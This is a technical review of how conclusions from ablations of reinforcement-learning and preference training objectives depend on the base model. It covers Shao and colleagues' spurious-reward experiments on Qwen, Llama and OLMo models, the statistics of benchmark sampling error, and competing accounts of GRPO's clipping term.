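# How far conclusions from preference and reinforcement learning ablations depend on the base model

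## What an ablation of a training objective claims

In an ablation study, researchers remove or change one part of a system, hold the rest fixed and measure the difference in performance. Researchers who train language models use ablations to find out which parts of a training method account for its results. The part they test is often a term in the training objective, the formula that training tries to maximise or minimise. They train a model once with the term and once without it, score both versions on a benchmark, and attribute the difference in scores to the term.

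Both versions start from the same model, and a different starting model can change the result. In the best-known case, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards raised the maths score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points but often did nothing for Meta's Llama models or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. The reason is still disputed, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty rewards, lists three competing explanations.

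### Pretraining, mid-training and fine-tuning

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large and varied body of text. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, selected body of data with more mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Fine-tuning, which many papers call post-training, then shapes how the model answers requests. The boundaries between these stages are loose. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that mid-training has no standard definition. They define it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually with more specialised data than pretraining and more data than post-training.

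The Olmo 3 models show how much training can come before fine-tuning, because their developers published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of mid-training, then 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text the model can handle. The mid-training data deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces (written-out steps leading to an answer) to prepare the model for fine-tuning. A model may therefore have practised a skill a good deal before anyone fine-tunes it for that skill. The amount of practice is often unknown, because, as Ettinger and colleagues point out, the leading open work on reinforcement learning builds on models whose developers have not disclosed their pretraining or mid-training data.

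The base model of a fine-tuning run is the model it starts from. It may be pretrained-only or instruction-tuned, meaning that it has already had some fine-tuning. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share much of their pretraining data, such as Qwen2.5, Llama 3 or OLMo 2. Shao and colleagues found that models in the same family mostly responded similarly to the same rewards, and conjectured that this was because their pretraining data was similar.

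### Verifiable rewards and the GRPO objective

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a kind of fine-tuning in which a program checks the model's answers. The model writes a solution to a maths problem, the program compares the final result with the answer key, and the solution earns a reward of, say, 1 if they match and 0 if not. Training then makes high-reward solutions more likely and low-reward ones less likely.

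Much of this research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer ought to do. GRPO does without that network and compares several answers to the same question with one another. For each question it samples a group of $G$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

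$$
\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+\dots+J_G}{G}\right],\qquad J_i=\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}
$$

Here $J_i$ is the contribution of answer $i$, $T_i$ is the number of tokens in that answer, and $t$ runs over those tokens.

$A_i$ is the group-normalised advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than its neighbours. With $r_i$ for the reward of answer $i$,

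$$
A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}
$$

If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every answer's reward equals the mean, so the question provides no training signal.

The probability ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the model now gives a token, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. The ratio starts at 1 and drifts as training makes several updates on the same batch of answers. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the clip removes the incentive to raise the probability of a token in a good answer once its ratio passes 1.2 (for example, from 0.10 to above 0.12), or to lower the probability of a token in a bad answer once its ratio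 falls below 0.8. If training makes only one update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*'s own run, the ratio is still 1 and the clip never acts, so removing it would have no effect on any model.

The KL penalty discourages the model $\pi_\theta$ from moving far from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the one training started from. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it at each token as $x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. It was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and other researchers use a far smaller value or drop the penalty.

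Each of these parts can be ablated, but the published advice about them conflicts. *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques, gives several examples. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, while a variant called Dr. GRPO omits this step. GRPO normalises rewards within the group, while REINFORCE++ normalises them across the whole batch. GRPO gives each answer equal weight whatever its length, while DAPO, another variant, gives equal weight to each token. Liu, Liu and colleagues think that differences in experimental settings, training data and starting models are a likely cause of the conflict.

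Similar questions arise for preference objectives such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which train a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

### The term effect, and how it can differ between models

For a base model $m$, the term effect is

$$
D(m) = \text{score with the part} - \text{score without it}
$$

where both runs start from $m$ and share everything else. The result depends on the base model when $D(a)$ and $D(b)$ differ for two base models $a$ and $b$. They may differ in size or in sign. A property of the base model that produces the difference, such as a skill it picked up in mid-training, is a moderator. A gap between the models' scores is a separate matter: if one model goes from 80 to 84 and another from 40 to 44, the term effect is the same.

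Sound experiments can lead to a false conclusion. In an invented example, two teams test the same new term in a training objective on different base models, with enough questions and repeated runs to rule out chance.

| Base model | Score without the term | Score with the term | Term effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 70 | +8 |
| B | 48 | 45 | −3 |

The team with model A writes that the term improves mathematical reasoning. It measured the effect on A correctly, and a replication on A would confirm the result. The team with model B also correctly found that the term did harm. The first team's mistake was to leave the model out of its claim, which therefore appears to cover B. The two effects differ by 11 points, which is larger than either effect.

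Liu, Liu and colleagues found opposite effects on accuracy within a single model family when they raised the upper limit of the clip from 0.20 to 0.28 on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On the instruction-tuned versions, the change kept output more varied during training and improved accuracy. On the pretrained-only versions, it made little difference to variety and lowered accuracy. The evidence consists of smoothed training curves, and the published configuration lists one random seed, so the size of the contrast is uncertain. Still, two papers that each tested a different one of these versions would have given opposite advice.

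### One model, models on average, every model

An ablation on model A directly supports only the claim that a term in the training objective helped A. Papers tend to generalize this to models in general, which can mean either that the term helps on average or that it helps every model, and these two claims need different evidence.

An average effect means little unless the researchers say which models it is meant to represent and how they chose their panel, the set of base models on which they test the claim. In the invented example, the mean effect over A and B is +2.5 points, which describes neither model. Adding two close relatives of A that also gain 8 points raises the mean to +5.25, although the term is unchanged. Someone deciding whether to use the term on a new model would also want to know how much the effects vary across the panel.

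The claim about every model is easier to refute, because Model B alone refutes it. It is also much harder to establish, because testing a finite set of models can't prove it. The claim does become more believable if it holds for every model in a varied set.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) refer to LLMs in general in their title, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, but their experiments used two base models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B. They list the focus on Qwen as a limitation in an appendix. Liu, Liu and colleagues likewise offer practitioners general guidelines for choosing techniques, but caution near the end that conclusions "may vary across LLM families", since they used only Qwen3.

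A mathematical argument can extend part of a result to models that were not tested. Zhu and colleagues show mathematically that penalising a wrong answer lowers the probability of the penalised token and raises the probabilities of the others in proportion to what they already had. This holds for any model that computes token probabilities in the standard way. But the effect on accuracy depends on whether the tokens that gain probability are good ones, which varies with the base model. Zhu and colleagues recommend their method for cases where the model's prior knowledge is strong, with Qwen as the example.

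### Benchmarks, pass@k and sampling error

Most ablations in this literature use three sources of maths problems. MATH-500 contains 500 competition-style problems from the larger MATH collection. The AIME is an American high-school competition with 30 problems a year, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999 (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 2025). The AMC is the easier competition from which students qualify for the AIME.

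Leading models have largely mastered all of this. *Riemann-Bench* (2026) reports near-perfect AIME scores for them, and according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by summer 2026 they had reached about 90% or more on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a far more advanced test. Researchers still use the older benchmarks because they run most ablations on small open models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before Shao and colleagues trained it, so its score had room to rise or fall. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scores 96.2% on MATH, so further training could add at most 3.8 points. If a term in the training objective appears to have different effects on this model and a weaker one, that ceiling could be the only cause.

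The score itself needs a definition, because a model can answer the same question many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Researchers usually draw a larger number of answers $n$, count the correct ones $c$, and compute for each question

$$
\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}
$$

then average over the questions. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. With two correct answers out of eight, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is about 0.79. The choice of $k$ can change the verdict. In Zhu and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO raised pass@1 on MATH from 63.2% to 76.3% but lowered pass@256 from 96.9% to 95.5%. A term effect is therefore an effect on a stated measure, as well as on a stated model.

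Any such score also has sampling error, since a different set of similar questions would have given a somewhat different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for questions marked right or wrong as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the share correct and $n$ is now the number of questions. For 500 questions at 70% accuracy, that is about 2 points. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so a gain must be nearly 6 points for the 95% interval to exclude zero. On the 30 questions of one year's AIME, a score of 70% has a standard error of more than 8 points.

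An ablation normally gives both versions of the model the same questions, and Miller recommends analysing the difference question by question. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the error from 2.9 points to about 2. Averaging several answers to each question also helps. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is evenly spread, four answers per question halve the variance, but no number of answers removes more than two thirds of it. Neither method accounts for variation between training runs, which adds further error.

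Base-model dependence is harder to detect than a term's effect on one model, because $D(a) - D(b)$ involves four scores instead of two. With 500 questions, all four scores near 70% and no pairing, the standard error of this difference is about 4.1 points. If a term adds 5 points on one model and 1 point on another, the 4-point gap is within one standard error, so it doesn't show that the term's effect depends on the model.

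## Repeating a reward ablation on other model families

Researchers can ablate the reward in RLVR by replacing only the program that scores the answers and running the same training again. Shao and colleagues compared five ways of scoring on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then repeated the comparison on nine other base models. They released the paper in June 2025 and revised it in February 2026, and it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML that year. The headline gains for correct and random rewards are the same in both versions.

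### Five rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

The training questions came from DeepScaleR, a public collection of maths problems with known answers. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, each answer received a reward of 0 or 1, and GRPO updated the model. Shao and colleagues left out the KL penalty and kept the learning rate and batch sizes constant. The table gives the gains on MATH-500, in percentage points, over the starting score of 49.4%.

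| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain at step 150 | Gain at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The answer matches the answer key | +28.8 | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer matches the most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | +27.0 | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | The answer matches a label known to be wrong | +24.2 | +24.1 |
| Random | Chance alone, with probability one half | +15.6 | +21.4 |
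| Format | The answer contains a non-empty box, whatever is in it | +22.0 | +13.8 |

The figures for step 150 come from a single checkpoint, while those for step 300 are smoothed over ten steps.

These substitutes differ in how much information they carry about the right answer. A majority vote can carry a lot when the model is good at the task, because the vote is then often right. The format reward does not depend on the mathematics, but it trains the model to follow the instruction in Qwen2.5-Math's system prompt to put the final answer in a box.

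The incorrect reward is harder to interpret because it also changes which questions the model trains on. Shao and colleagues labelled the whole dataset by majority vote, kept only the questions where the vote was wrong, and rewarded answers that matched the wrong vote. They suggest two reasons this could still help. First, many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the reasoning that leads to them may be mostly sound. Second, an answer can only match a label if the grading program can extract it, so the reward partly works as a format reward.

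Only the random reward is independent of what the model writes. When each answer has a one-half probability of being rewarded, about eight of the 16 answers get an advantage near +1 and the others get one near −1. If most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are too, and the two effects cancel on average. Rewarding mostly right answers therefore doesn't explain why the random reward helps.

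The gain did not depend on a reward probability of one half. Shao and colleagues also tried 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and the score eventually rose by 15 to 20 points each time. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain a rewarded one, so nearly all questions give no training signal. A probability of zero left the model unchanged, as the GRPO formula predicts. Under the standard loss, runs with different random seeds also gained consistently, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the result.

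The 29.1-point gain measures the effect of the whole training run, because it compares a trained model with an untrained one. The contribution of correct scoring is the difference between the correct-reward and random-reward runs, which is 7.7 points at step 300. That is nearly three standard errors for independent scores on 500 questions, without accounting for variation between training runs. At step 150 the difference is 13.2 points, because the random-reward run was still improving, so the measured contribution depends on when training stops.

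The finding that all the spurious rewards helped is more stable than their order. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a co-author's account from the first release, gives gains of 15.8 points for random rewards and 19.8 for format rewards. In the June paper, the random reward is ahead of the format reward by 7.6 points. The gain from correct rewards also rose, from 24.6 to 29.1 points. Someone repeating the experiment should expect differences of this size and shouldn't conclude much from which spurious reward produces the largest gain.

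### The same rewards on the other nine models

The full panel had two models from Qwen2.5-Math, two from the general-purpose Qwen2.5, four from Llama 3 and two from OLMo 2. Some were only pretrained and others were instruction-tuned. One run took about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs. At that rate, testing five rewards on ten models would take roughly 9,600 GPU-hours, which may be one reason so many papers test only one base model.

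| Base models | MATH-500 before training (%) | Rewards that clearly helped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.5B | 49.4 and 36.2 | All five |
| Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5B | 41.6 and 3.0 | Correct, majority vote, format, incorrect |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | Correct, majority vote |
| OLMo-2-7B and its instruction-tuned version | 9.0 and 21.4 | Correct |

Spurious rewards generally brought no gain on the other three Llama models (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the pretrained-only Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B). Some runs on models outside the Qwen families lowered the score.

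The format and incorrect rewards helped all four Qwen models, which fits the common summary that Qwen differs from every other model family. The random reward fits that summary less well. Shao and colleagues leave it out when they list the rewards that clearly helped the two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. Its effect also varied with size within Qwen2.5-Math, where the 1.5B model took more than 100 steps to improve and gained only 4.9 points on the AMC. Shao and colleagues conjecture that larger models retain more knowledge from pretraining that such rewards can bring out, but this remains a guess because they tested only two sizes in each Qwen family.

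The effect of the majority-vote reward also varied by model. It helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but did not clearly help the OLMo models. A plausible reason is that it rewards whatever answer the model already prefers, so training improves accuracy when that answer is usually right and reinforces the mistake when it is usually wrong. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, tested this idea in a simulation with a parameter that sets how often the model's most common answer is correct. When the parameter was 0.80, majority-vote rewards raised accuracy by 11.6 points over random rewards, and correct rewards added only another 0.7. At 0.35, majority-vote rewards lowered accuracy by 5.3 points relative to random rewards, and correct rewards raised it by 34.8 points over majority-vote rewards.

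The simulation shows that a reward's effect can change sign with the base model's starting ability, but it is weak evidence about real training. Gao did not train a language model with reinforcement learning. A separate pilot run at 0.25 found a small positive effect of majority voting, although the main runs at 0.20 and 0.35 had found negative effects. Random rewards had no effect at any setting, so the simulation lacks whatever produced the 21-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

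### Questions written after the models

Shao and colleagues also tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. The 2025 questions came out after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the panel. On the 2024 exam, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from correct rewards and about 10 points each from format, incorrect and random rewards. On the 2025 exam, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

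Each AIME score averages eight attempts at 30 questions, so a gain of 4.5 points means fewer than one and a half more questions answered correctly, on average. Shao and colleagues caution that differences under about 2 points may mean nothing. The spurious gain drops from about 10 points to between zero and 4.5 on new questions, which suggests that part of it disappears, but the scores are too imprecise to show how much.

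The drop also has more than one possible cause. Shao and colleagues speculate that the 2025 questions are further from what Qwen saw in pretraining, so a spurious reward has less existing knowledge to bring out. The same pattern would appear if the older questions had leaked into the training data. A difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions could also contribute.

The other models gave similar but noisier results. Outside Qwen, only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved notably on the AIME, and only when it was rewarded for correct answers or for answers that matched the majority vote.

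### Rerunning two published methods

Shao and colleagues designed the five rewards as controls. They also used the same ten base models to rerun two methods that other researchers had seriously proposed.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The model answers each question many times, and its most common answer serves as the label, so the labels change as the model changes. The majority-vote reward in the main experiment used fixed labels from separate training questions, so scores from the two experiments are not directly comparable.

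One-example reinforcement learning trains a model repeatedly on a single maths problem with its correct answer. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 26.0 points, close to the 29.1 points gained from training on the whole dataset.

TTRL and one-example training both worked consistently on the Qwen models but often produced no gain on the Llama and OLMo models, with a few exceptions. This matters more for the literature than the random-reward result, because nobody was proposing random rewards as a training method. A reader of the original TTRL or one-example papers could reasonably have tried either method on Llama.

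Shao and colleagues describe weaknesses of the reruns in an appendix. They ran TTRL with its public code and original settings on every model, and did not search widely for better settings on the new ones. For the one-example method, they used the same problem on all ten models, although the method's developers had said that different models may need different problems. They also left out the original objective's entropy term, which keeps the model's output varied.

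Their results on Qwen2.5-7B show how much such choices can matter. The rerun reached 54.8% on MATH-500, while the original developers' released model scored 71.2% when Shao and colleagues evaluated it. Both started from the same base model, which scored 41.6%, so the gains were 13.2 and 29.6 points. A similar 16-point shortfall on Llama or OLMo could hide a real gain. The reruns show that the published settings do not transfer reliably to other families, but not whether tuned settings would.

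### Open-ended tasks and learned rewards

The experiments so far held the task fixed and changed the base model. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the task in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, testing random rewards on open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 10,000 such requests and drew each reward at random between 0 and 1. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward model, a separate network that scores answers according to human preferences.

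| Average over five open-ended benchmarks | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |

The reward model's results show that both Qwen models had plenty of room to improve under this algorithm. Random rewards achieved about 7% of that improvement on the smaller model and 4% on the larger, but on MATH-500 they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B about 74% of the gain from correct rewards. Jiang and colleagues report that random rewards also do little for Llama 3.1 on this task, so the contrast between Qwen and Llama disappears here.

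Some of the difference may come from the set-up. Jiang and colleagues used general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, and the objective they give includes a KL penalty, which Shao and colleagues left out. Jiang and colleagues' maths results are also mixed. After random-reward training on open-ended requests, the 3B model's MATH score rose from 54.0 to 59.7, slightly above the 59.6 it reached with the reward model, while the 7B model's fell from 69.4 to 68.3. With only one score for each condition, it isn't clear whether the 3B model's gain would recur.

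The results of Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, raise a similar question about a reward that does carry information. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts and varied the prompts and the source of the reward. Training on maths problems with a verifier that checked the final answer raised the MATH-500 score from 71.6 to 79.8. Replacing the verifier with a reward model that never saw the reference answers gave 78.8, and using the same reward model on ordinary chat prompts gave 79.2.

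The choice of reward mattered far more for conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, the score rose from 4.3 to 29.9 with the verifier on maths problems and to 61.2 with the reward model on chat prompts. Yin and colleagues conclude that the source of the prompts and the type of reward affect gains in conversation but have little effect on gains in maths and code.

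They suggest that a good reward model may encode something about correctness. Their error analysis supports a real improvement in reasoning, because the share of MATH-500 answers with wrong reasoning fell from 26.6% to about 20%, and formatting mistakes were rare from the start. But if Qwen3 resembles Qwen2.5-Math, almost any reward might raise its maths score, and the similarity between the verifier and the reward model would tell us little about either. A random-reward run on the same model would help separate these explanations, but the eight main configurations don't include one.

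Yin and colleagues ran the same recipe on Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In their main findings, they claim robustness across model sizes and reward models. Their conclusion about maths most needs support from models outside the Qwen family, because spurious rewards have produced large gains in maths on Qwen models.

### What a failed repeat establishes

The flat scores on OLMo 2 do not invalidate the original measurement on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But since random rewards can also raise Qwen's scores, a gain on Qwen alone is poor evidence that a new reward carries useful information. In a summary for ICML, Shao and colleagues recommend testing several model families and including spurious rewards as controls. Using another family tests how far the result extends, and training the original model with random rewards tests whether the reward's content mattered there.

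A reward's failure to improve a new model is informative only if that model could have improved in that set-up. Both OLMo 2 models meet this condition, because correct rewards raised their scores while spurious ones did not. Shao and colleagues also tried three models that do not meet it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the Llama model Tulu 3 had already gone through reinforcement learning, and they improved very little with nearly any reward. Even correct rewards brought the two Qwen models minimal gains. Shao and colleagues think that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had already reached its ceiling. A team that tested a new reward only on that model would find no effect and learn almost nothing about the reward.

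Even an informative failure to replicate doesn't show which property of the base model changed the result, because model families differ in many ways at once. Starting accuracy alone does not separate the models that gained from those that didn't. Qwen2.5-1.5B began at 3.0% and gained from format and incorrect rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began at 36.8% and did not. A score as low as 3.0% may partly reflect badly formatted answers. Shao and colleagues also gave the Qwen2.5-Math models their official system prompt and gave the other models none. Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences. One such comparison is between Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra maths training, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which did not.

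Several explanations remain possible. The benchmark questions may have leaked into Qwen's training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also tends to write Python code as it reasons, and spurious rewards made it do so more often. Haoze Wu et al. (2026) find in *Mirage or Method?* that many surprising results of this kind appear only where the base model already suits the task. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the baselines, arguing that a model trained for reasoning should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt.

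Shao and colleagues attribute the random-reward gain to GRPO's clip, which they think strengthens habits the model already has. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, based on separate runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Even if Shao and colleagues are right, the clip is the same for every base model, so the difference between families must come from the habits it strengthens.

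## Ablating the clipping term under random rewards

Three teams have tested whether clipping in GRPO causes the gain from training on random rewards. The first found that the gain depended on clipping, the second found that training with clipping could raise or lower accuracy, and the third saw gains without clipping. All three used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so differences between base models can't explain the disagreement.

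### Why random rewards should teach nothing

The advantages in a GRPO group always add up to zero, and a random reward favours no answer over another, so each answer's expected advantage must be zero. Without a clip, the expected push on a token is

$$
\mathbb{E}[A_i\,\nabla_\theta\rho_{i,t}]=\mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\rho_{i,t}]=0
$$

where $\nabla_\theta\rho_{i,t}$ is the change in the model's parameters that raises the token's probability fastest. The expectation splits into two factors because the reward is independent of the answer.

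The push is zero only on average. In any single update, some answers happen to get positive advantages, and the model moves towards them. Over hundreds of updates, these random moves can add up to a large change in accuracy. The theory therefore predicts a flat accuracy curve when researchers average over many random seeds, but accuracy in an individual run may still rise or fall.

### How the clip could favour likely tokens

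The clip upsets this balance, because it blocks any push that would take a token's probability ratio further outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. Shao and colleagues worked out what is left when the advantages are random. Let $\mu$ be the chance of a positive advantage times its average size, which is the same on the negative side. The expected push is then

$$
\begin{cases}
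+\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho_{i,t} & \text{if } \rho_{i,t}<1-\varepsilon\\
0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le\rho_{i,t}\le 1+\varepsilon\\
-\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho_{i,t} & \text{if } \rho_{i,t}>1+\varepsilon
\end{cases}
$$

Once a token's probability moves above the upper limit or below the lower one, clipping leaves only the updates that push it back towards the value it had when the model wrote the answer.

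A pull towards the old probabilities would not by itself strengthen any habit. The proposed explanation also requires rare tokens to hit the upper limit more easily than common ones. The limit leaves a token's probability room to rise by $\varepsilon$ times its old value, so with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ a token at 0.5 has room to rise by 0.1, and a token at 0.01 by only 0.002. Rare tokens also use up their room faster. A language model gives each token a raw score and converts these scores into probabilities, and the table shows the effect of raising one token's score by 0.2.

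| Old probability | Upper limit | New probability | Ratio of new to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0122 | 1.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 0.85 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 1.03 |

Only the rare token passes its limit, because the limit for the token at 0.85 is above 1, which no probability can exceed. Once the rare token passes its limit, a high random reward can't raise its probability any further, but a low one can still reduce it. Shao and colleagues conclude that the clip holds back unlikely tokens and concentrates probability on what the model already tends to write.

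The lower clip works in the opposite direction, since it limits further decreases for tokens whose probability has already dropped. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) proved, for a simplified model of training with random rewards, that under certain conditions the upper clip lowers entropy and the lower clip raises it. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so low entropy means predictable output. In one version of the proof, the upper clip lowers entropy if the tokens it acts on are less likely, on average, than the tokens the model usually produces.

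That condition need not hold for every model, but Park and colleagues argue that it holds for pretrained language models because a few likely tokens take up most of the probability at each step. They report that entropy falls under random rewards across a broad set of model families. If they are right, clipping makes Llama more predictable too, and only the effect on accuracy differs between families.

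### Three ways of removing the clip

The idea of testing the clip came from earlier work with ordinary rewards. DAPO's developers had noticed that output quickly lost variety during training, and they blamed the clip's upper limit. According to a co-author's account on Interconnects, the team behind the random-reward experiments hoped to find that the clip made Qwen write code more often and that this raised its scores.

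In their standard set-up, the model wrote 1,024 answers at a time (16 to each of 64 questions) and then made eight updates, each on 128 of those answers. The ratio is 1 at the first update, so the clip can only act on the later seven. Shao and colleagues removed its effect in three ways:

- They deleted the clip from the loss and left everything else alone.
- They raised the number of answers per update from 128 to 1,024, so that each batch of answers produced one update.
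- They cut the number of questions per batch from 64 to 8, which again left one update per batch.

With the clip, accuracy and code use rose as in the main experiment, and the average probability of the tokens in the model's answers also rose. Without the clip, that average stayed roughly constant, and none of the three versions tested reproduced the pattern over 650 training steps.

Repeating the runs with different random seeds complicated the result. The clipped runs gained consistently. When Shao and colleagues removed the clip from the loss, the outcome varied greatly by seed, and some runs reached high accuracy. The runs with one update per batch stayed within a steady range, neither very high nor very low.

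The steadier versions are weaker evidence than they look, because they made only one eighth as many updates per training step, so their 650 steps included only as many updates as about 81 steps of the standard version. The random reward was also the slowest of the five rewards to take effect in the main experiment. A flat curve could therefore mean that the clip is necessary for a gain, or that the model had changed too little for any gain to appear. The second method also averages each update over eight times as many answers, which reduces the noise.

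Of the three ablations, only deleting the clip from the loss holds the rest of training fixed, as a term-level ablation should. It also gave the most erratic results. Shao and colleagues report that unclipped runs did not improve meaningfully on average, and suggest that noisy updates sometimes reinforce a useful habit by accident. That is a reasonable guess, but it would also mean that a single unclipped run could have supported almost any conclusion.

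The June 2025 abstract left the exact mechanism behind the gain to future work, while the abstract of the February 2026 revision offers bias from the clipping term as the explanation.

### Algorithms without a clip

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, tested four algorithms by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with random rewards. Every model earns the same expected reward under random rewards, so an algorithm that follows the true gradient of expected reward should not change performance on average.

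PPO and GRPO both clip. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other answers in the group from each answer's reward. This is the same as GRPO's subtraction apart from a constant factor, but RLOO neither divides by the standard deviation nor clips. REBEL takes pairs of answers and fits the change in their relative probability to the difference between their rewards.

RLOO and REBEL raised accuracy when the rewards were correct and left it flat when the rewards were random. Under random rewards, PPO and GRPO could raise or lower accuracy considerably. GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another.

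Oertell and colleagues then ran a test without a language model, using a two-armed bandit, a task in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses between two options and receives a reward for each choice. Both options gave the same reward on average. REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient method, showed no preference, whereas GRPO drifted towards whichever option it was more likely to choose at the start. This supports the direction of the bias that Shao and colleagues derived, in an experiment that didn't involve Qwen, mathematics or leaked benchmark questions.

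The result on accuracy is harder to reconcile with that of Oertell and colleagues, who saw GRPO move Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy both up and down. A pull towards likely behaviour should move a given model's accuracy in the same direction each time. A weak bias combined with strong noise could produce both findings, and the balance between bias and noise would depend on the training settings.

Replacing GRPO with RLOO or REBEL also changes more than the clip, so it is a different experiment from removing the clip from GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves the average advantage at zero when rewards are random, so it is an unlikely source of the bias, but it alters the size of the updates. The RLOO runs were flat, while Shao and colleagues got erratic runs from GRPO without its clip.

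### Runs that improved without the clip

The most direct challenge comes from Chen, Li and colleagues in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025, then ICLR 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same questions as Shao and colleagues, with the same learning rate and batch size, 16 answers per question and no KL penalty. They ran several seeds with clipping and several without.

Their results were nearly the opposite of the earlier ones. Unclipped runs often improved on MATH-500, and clipped runs could decline. They also tried tighter limits, with six runs each at $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Some runs failed to improve, but the successful ones ended near 70% however tight the clip was.

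The clip also affected only about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%, compared with a usual rate below 1% in GRPO training. Chen and colleagues calculated that, under their settings, the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper clip. They concluded that the correction is too small to provide a useful training signal.

The sizes alone don't support that conclusion. Under random rewards, the unclipped part has no consistent direction, so its contributions largely cancel, while a small correction that keeps pointing the same way adds up. Accumulated noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, while a steady bias grows in proportion to the number of steps. In the simplest case, a bias one seventeenth the size of the noise at each step catches up after 17², or about 290, steps. The real correction may be smaller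 or less steady than this.

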